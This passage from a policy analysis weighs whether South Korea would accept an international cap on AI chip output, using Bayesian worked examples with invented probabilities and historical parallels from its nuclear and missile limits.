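Supporters of the inference can answer some of these objections. The government can lower the threshold as quickly as it can raise it, which could matter after a serious accident. The frontier AI project may also bring a Korean developer above the threshold within a few years, in which case the burden would no longer fall only on foreigners. Their best reply is that Article 32 gives Korean officials practice at counting computing power and checking technical reports, which governments would need to do under a cap. That practice makes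 a cap more likely to work if Seoul accepts one, but it doesn't give Seoul a reason to accept.

The skeptics' best reply is that Seoul could reject a cap without the embarrassment of breaking a promise. It has promised nothing about chips, and it could truthfully say that it had kept its 2024 commitments. Skeptics also have a good answer on compute as a measure of risk, since the decree doesn't rely on compute alone, and using a rough measure to decide who must file reports is very different from using it to decide how many chips a factory may make.

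The skeptics have the better of this argument, mainly because nothing in the case for yes involves a loss to the chip industry.

### A worked example

The formula from the first section can combine these signals. Suppose again a 10% chance that Seoul is willing to accept a cap that also binds its rivals. The probabilities in the table are invented, and those for the summit and the law err on the side of showing that Seoul is willing.

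| Act | Probability if willing | Probability if unwilling | Ratio | Odds afterward | Chance afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 0.111 | 10% |
| Hosting the summit | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.29 | 0.143 | 12.5% |
| Adopting the threshold | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.214 | 17.6% |
| Refusing to slow down | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.071 | 6.7% |

The odds in each row are the previous odds multiplied by the new ratio. The chance equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so in the last row it is 0.071 ÷ 1.071, or about 7%. The two friendly acts raise the estimate by almost eight percentage points, and the refusal lowers it by more than that.

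Other inputs give quite different answers:

| Change to the example | Final chance |
|---|---|
| Start at 5% | 3.3% |
| Start at 30% | 21.6% |
| Threshold equally likely from both kinds of government (0.9 and 0.9) | 4.5% |
| Refusal likely from both kinds of government (0.7 and 0.95) | 13.6% |
| Summit ratio 1.06, threshold ratio 1, refusal ratio 0.74 | 8% |

The fourth row matters most for the argument because the three acts together raise the estimate there. A government that would accept a limit on everyone might well refuse to slow down alone, as Bae did in September. If a willing government would have refused to slow down alone more than about 47% of the time, the evidence in the main example no longer counts against willingness. The last row uses the ratios that seemed most realistic for each act separately in the earlier sections, and its final estimate is slightly below the starting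 one.

All of these calculations treat the three acts as independent, which they probably aren't. On the numbers above, 70 of 100 unwilling governments would host a summit and 60 would adopt a threshold. About 42 would do both if the two decisions were unrelated, but all 60 might do both if the wish to be a leading AI power drives both decisions. Among 100 willing governments, the 90 that host might also be the 90 that adopt a threshold. The two acts together would then have a ratio of 90 ÷ 60, or 1.5, instead of the 1.93 that comes from multiplying the separate ratios. Hosting would add no evidence beyond the threshold, and the final estimate in the main example would drop from 6.7% to 5.3%.

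The same ambition also makes a refusal to slow down more likely, even from a government willing to accept a cap on chips. Suppose that among governments keen enough on AI to do both of the other things, 60% of the willing ones and 95% of the unwilling ones would refuse. The estimate then ends at 9.5%, almost where it started. If this ambition explains everything Seoul did, its actions are hardly any evidence of whether it would accept a cap.

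The starting estimate therefore matters more than the signals. The best way to improve that estimate is to look at how Seoul responded when other countries asked it to give up something valuable.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) bars countries without nuclear weapons from acquiring them and opens their nuclear facilities to inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). South Korea's National Assembly had put off ratifying it since 1968. In the early 1970s, the country's dictator, President Park Chung-hee, started a secret nuclear weapons program. He had lost confidence in American protection after Washington decided to withdraw 20,000 of its 63,000 troops from South Korea, according to Burr (2017), *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*.

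The decisive pressure on the treaty came from Canada, which was negotiating to sell South Korea heavy-water reactors and made ratification a condition of the sale. According to the Wilson Center, Park accepted the ultimatum on 7 March 1975 on his ministers' advice.

South Korea kept pursuing the means to make a bomb. On 12 April it signed a contract with a French company for a reprocessing plant, which would separate plutonium from used reactor fuel (Choi and Lee, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, 2024). Korean officials said the plant was for research. American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

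This episode resembles the question about chips quite closely. Seoul accepted an international rule but held on to the industrial capability that worried the rule's supporters. It ratified in the spring of 1975 and did not give up the plant for the rest of that year, so ratification was not a reliable sign that it would soon do so.

Washington had to press much harder to stop the plant. It threatened to withdraw a request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2, a nuclear power reactor, according to a memo at the National Security Archive. Canada delayed its own reactor agreement. Washington also offered help with nuclear power and support for talks on a reprocessing plant shared by several countries in the region.

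Korean officials objected strongly to unequal treatment. Lho Shing-yong, the acting foreign minister, told the American ambassador that Japan was doing the "same thing", although Japan had not yet ratified the treaty. The ambassador reported home that the difference in treatment "clearly sticks in Korea's craw", as Burr documents.

Choi and Lee argue that Park's government was willing to stop in return for concessions and held out for larger ones. President Ford assured Seoul that American troops and nuclear weapons would stay in Korea. The French president, Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, kept delaying his approval of the project, and Seoul canceled the contract in January 1976. Park suspended the weapons program that December, though some related activity continued, according to a CIA report discussed in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*.

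South Korea has stayed in the NPT ever since and has no nuclear weapons. This limit has lasted best of the three. It also has the most members and a permanent inspectorate, and is backed by an American security guarantee.

### Renouncing enrichment and reprocessing in 1992

In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw its deployed tactical nuclear weapons, including those in South Korea. His officials wanted both Koreas to give up reprocessing and uranium enrichment, which makes reactor fuel or, if taken further, material for bombs. According to Wampler (2017), in *Engaging North Korea*, they weren't sure Seoul would agree, possibly because it wanted to keep the option of reprocessing. That autumn the South Korean national security adviser was still telling the Americans that Seoul would not propose a mutual ban.

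By the end of the year Seoul had changed its position. The two Koreas agreed to a joint declaration, which took effect in February 1992 and bars both from having enrichment or reprocessing facilities. President Roh Tae-woo later wrote in his memoir that he had wanted to take the initiative and prevent a North Korean nuclear program (Kang 2011, *Denuclearization was pre-emptive move against Pyongyang*). Roh had reason to stress his own initiative and play down American persuasion, but both explanations could be true. Bush also publicly endorsed Roh's non-nuclear policy and, in the same remarks, reaffirmed the American commitment to defend South Korea (GovInfo, *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*).

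The two sides never verified the agreement. South Korea wanted inspections of military sites at 24 hours' notice. North Korea demanded access to every American base in the South but would open only its Yongbyon nuclear complex. A joint commission met 13 times without agreeing on an inspection system, and no inspection under the declaration took place, according to NTI's *Joint Declaration of South and North Korea on the Denuclearization*. In 2002 North Korea admitted to a secret enrichment program.

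South Korea has still not built an enrichment or reprocessing plant, more than 30 years after accepting a limit that its partner broke. However, it disclosed in 2004 that its scientists had enriched a small amount of uranium in a laboratory in 2000. Its restraint also isn't purely voluntary, because its nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States separately restricts what it may do with American fuel.

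Seoul now wants more freedom to enrich or reprocess. According to Kim (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Is a Test Case*, it asked for advance American consent to do so in the talks that led to the current cooperation agreement of 2015, but failed to get it. Presidents Lee and Trump later agreed to widen Korea's rights, and formal negotiations on carrying out the agreements from their October 2025 summit began in June 2026 (Park, 2026, *S. Korea, US align on nuclear submarines*). The journalist 유신모 wrote that by July the working-level talks on enrichment and reprocessing were going much more slowly than expected.

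That month the United States signed a nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia that could eventually allow enrichment on Saudi soil. The Korea Times editorial *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) demanded the same treatment for Korea. Lho had made nearly the same complaint about Japan half a century earlier. Separate talks on American fuel for Korean nuclear-powered submarines were also making no progress in November, according to the journalist 송지원.

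### The missile guidelines, 1979 to 2021

In 1979, South Korea agreed to limit its ballistic missiles to a range of 180 kilometers and a payload of 500 kilograms in return for American missile technology (Defense News, *US lifts missile restrictions on South Korea, ending range and warhead limits*, 2021). Washington made the bargain partly to discourage Seoul from building a nuclear force, according to Kim's *U.S. Lifts Missile Limits on South Korea* (2021).

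Over the following decades the two governments revised the guidelines four times. A 1997 revision allowed a range of 300 kilometers with a 500-kilogram warhead. In 2001 South Korea joined the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that restrict missile exports, as a condition of looser limits on its own missiles. The range limit rose to 800 kilometers in 2012, according to NTI's *South Korea Missile Overview*. In May 2021, Presidents Moon Jae-in and Joe Biden ended the guidelines, and the Korean politician Chung Sye-kyun celebrated "missile sovereignty".

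Seoul had a strong argument for each revision because North Korea's arsenal was growing, and Washington, the only other party, had less and less reason to resist. A chip cap might weaken in the same way if it depended on one powerful government's continued interest.

South Korea has used its freedom from the limits. On 8 October 2026 it first tested a hypersonic glide vehicle, a weapon that separates from its booster and maneuvers toward its target at very high speed. President Lee watched the launch and then inspected the Hyunmoo-5, a very heavy missile for destroying bunkers, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea conducts 1st test launch of hypersonic glide vehicle* (2026). Korean engineers had clearly kept and extended their skills under the limits. Memory makers might do the same under a cap on output, but a ban on research into better chips would make this much harder.

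The guidelines mainly restricted what each missile could do. South Korea could build as many permitted missiles as it could afford, so even this long-lasting limit is more like a ceiling on chip performance than a cap on chip production.

### Where the comparison with chips fails

The nuclear and missile cases show that South Korea can accept limits on a strategic technology and keep to them for decades. They are much less useful for estimating what South Korea would want in return for limiting chip output.

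Money is one reason. The credits at stake in 1975 would be worth roughly $1.5 billion today, less than the value of South Korea's memory exports on an average day in November 2026. Canceling the reprocessing plant meant giving up no export business, and an American memo at the National Security Archive put the cost at "conceivably a few million dollars".

American protection could also replace much of what Park wanted from a bomb, because he wanted to deter North Korea and feared the United States would leave. A promise of military protection would not make up for lost chip sales or a lost lead over competitors. Guaranteed access to foreign AI models and accelerators might be a closer equivalent, since Seoul is building a frontier model partly because it fears losing that access.

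South Korea was also the customer in the 1970s, and foreign suppliers could refuse to sell to it. In memory chips it is a supplier, like France, which other governments had to talk out of a profitable sale. Choi and Lee show that this took a lot of work even with an ally. France was asking Washington for help with ballistic missiles and for a powerful computer, and its nuclear energy agency kept pursuing the Korean project while its president grew more cautious. A French official told the Americans that there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales, and that France would accept cancellation if the company recovered its costs. Korean negotiators could not claim that there is little money in memory chips.

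South Korea's chip plants still need American equipment, so Washington could press Seoul to accept a cap, much as Canada used its reactors as leverage. But that kind of pressure is easier to apply to a dictatorship that needs its first nuclear power stations than to a rich democracy whose chips American companies urgently want. Cutting equipment supplies would soon make memory scarcer for Nvidia and its customers.

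Finally, none of the three limits required China's consent. The United States could offer the troops, loans and missile technology itself, but it could not promise on its own that China's CXMT would stop expanding.

### When Seoul might agree

Four conditions would make Korean consent plausible. All four are inferences, because no Korean official appears to have set out terms for a cap on chip output. Two of them, equal treatment and trade secrets, resemble demands that officials have made on other subjects.

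South Korea may be more likely to accept a cap if both the United States and China take part. It depends on the United States for security and on China for a large share of its chip sales. KEI's *Cooperation on Semiconductor Supply Chains and Technology* describes Seoul as aligned with Washington's strategy but concerned about market access, because China is its largest trading partner. If only one of the two powers backed a cap, the other could punish South Korea for accepting it.

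Experts at an October 2026 roundtable raised this problem while discussing cooperation on AI and supply chains, not output caps. Kim Sung-han, a former national security adviser, thought Seoul needed to consult Washington before working with China on AI. According to Nam (2026), in *Korea urged to engage with both US, China on AI*, Lim Jong-in, a former presidential adviser on cybersecurity, saw opportunities for Korean memory in American efforts to exclude China, but warned that Beijing might retaliate. Lim cited the dispute over THAAD, an American missile defense system whose deployment in Korea led China to put economic pressure on Korean companies. Neither man speaks for the present government.

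A joint agreement between the United States and China would mean South Korea no longer had to choose between them. But American restrictions on Chinese competitors help make Korean memory so valuable, and an agreement might remove that advantage. Seoul could therefore prefer the present rivalry to a deal that treated the Chinese memory maker CXMT as a legitimate producer with its own quota.

**Rival producers face the same rule.** Korean officials have repeatedly asked for equal treatment, on nuclear reprocessing in 1975 and recently on chip tariffs. They would almost certainly ask for it again, but "equal" could mean several things. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Korean firms make 66 units of memory, Micron 24 and CXMT 10, and an agreement cuts the total by 20%. If each producer cut its output by a fifth, the Korean firms would make 52.8 units and keep their 66% share. If CXMT stayed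 at 10 because China insisted it was still catching up, the others would have to cut by about 22%, and the Korean share would fall to about 64%. If CXMT could double its output within the same total, the Korean share would fall to about 55%.

China could defend such an exemption with Bae's argument about countries that are still catching up. South Korea would find it awkward to reject that argument for memory chips while using it for AI models.

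South Korea would be more likely to accept a cap if someone compensated it for the losses. This is an inference from past bargains, in which Seoul got reactors, missile technology or security assurances. For a cap on accelerators, compensation could include tradable production rights, guaranteed purchases of HBM or a reserved supply of GPUs for Korean developers. A cap on memory might require less compensation, because higher prices could offset some of the losses.

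South Korea might also want stronger American security commitments in exchange for accepting a cap. *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* (Kim, 2026), by the former adviser who spoke at the roundtable, presents semiconductors as one of the strengths that make South Korea a pivotal partner in putting American AI to use. If Korean leaders share that view, they may fear that a smaller chip industry would make their country less important to Washington. Stronger security commitments would then be worth more to them than their cash value.

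**Inspectors can count chips without learning how companies make them.** Korean officials have also shown concern about companies having to disclose sensitive information. In 2023 the trade ministry objected that American chip subsidies required applicants to share detailed business information, which could infringe companies' management and technology rights. Inspections under an agreement that included China would worry Korean firms more, because the Chinese memory chipmaker CXMT would benefit greatly from learning their methods.

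Even simple production figures can give away a secret. Suppose inspectors publish that an HBM plant processed 10,000 wafers, each with room for 600 memory chips, and shipped 400,000 stacks of 12 chips:

(400,000 × 12) ÷ (10,000 × 600) = 80%

A competitor can now work out that about 80% of the chips ended up in finished stacks. This figure, the yield, largely determines a memory maker's costs, and companies guard it closely. An agreement could reduce the problem by having inspectors publish only the number of stacks or only a national total. The inspectors would still need the wafer count to check for hidden production, so they would have to keep it confidential, perhaps in an international body that employed no one from competing firms.

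The inter-Korean inspections of 1992 failed after the two governments signed an agreement without settling inspectors' access, a dispute they never resolved. Seoul would therefore be safer if it settled which rooms inspectors could enter, what they could measure and who would see the results before it accepted any limit on chip output.

The 10% estimate in the worked example assumes that the first two conditions are met, so that both powers support the cap and it binds Korea's rivals. If either were missing, the chance of Korean consent would be lower. Negotiators who had secured both could probably raise it most by offering compensation and writing careful rules for inspection.
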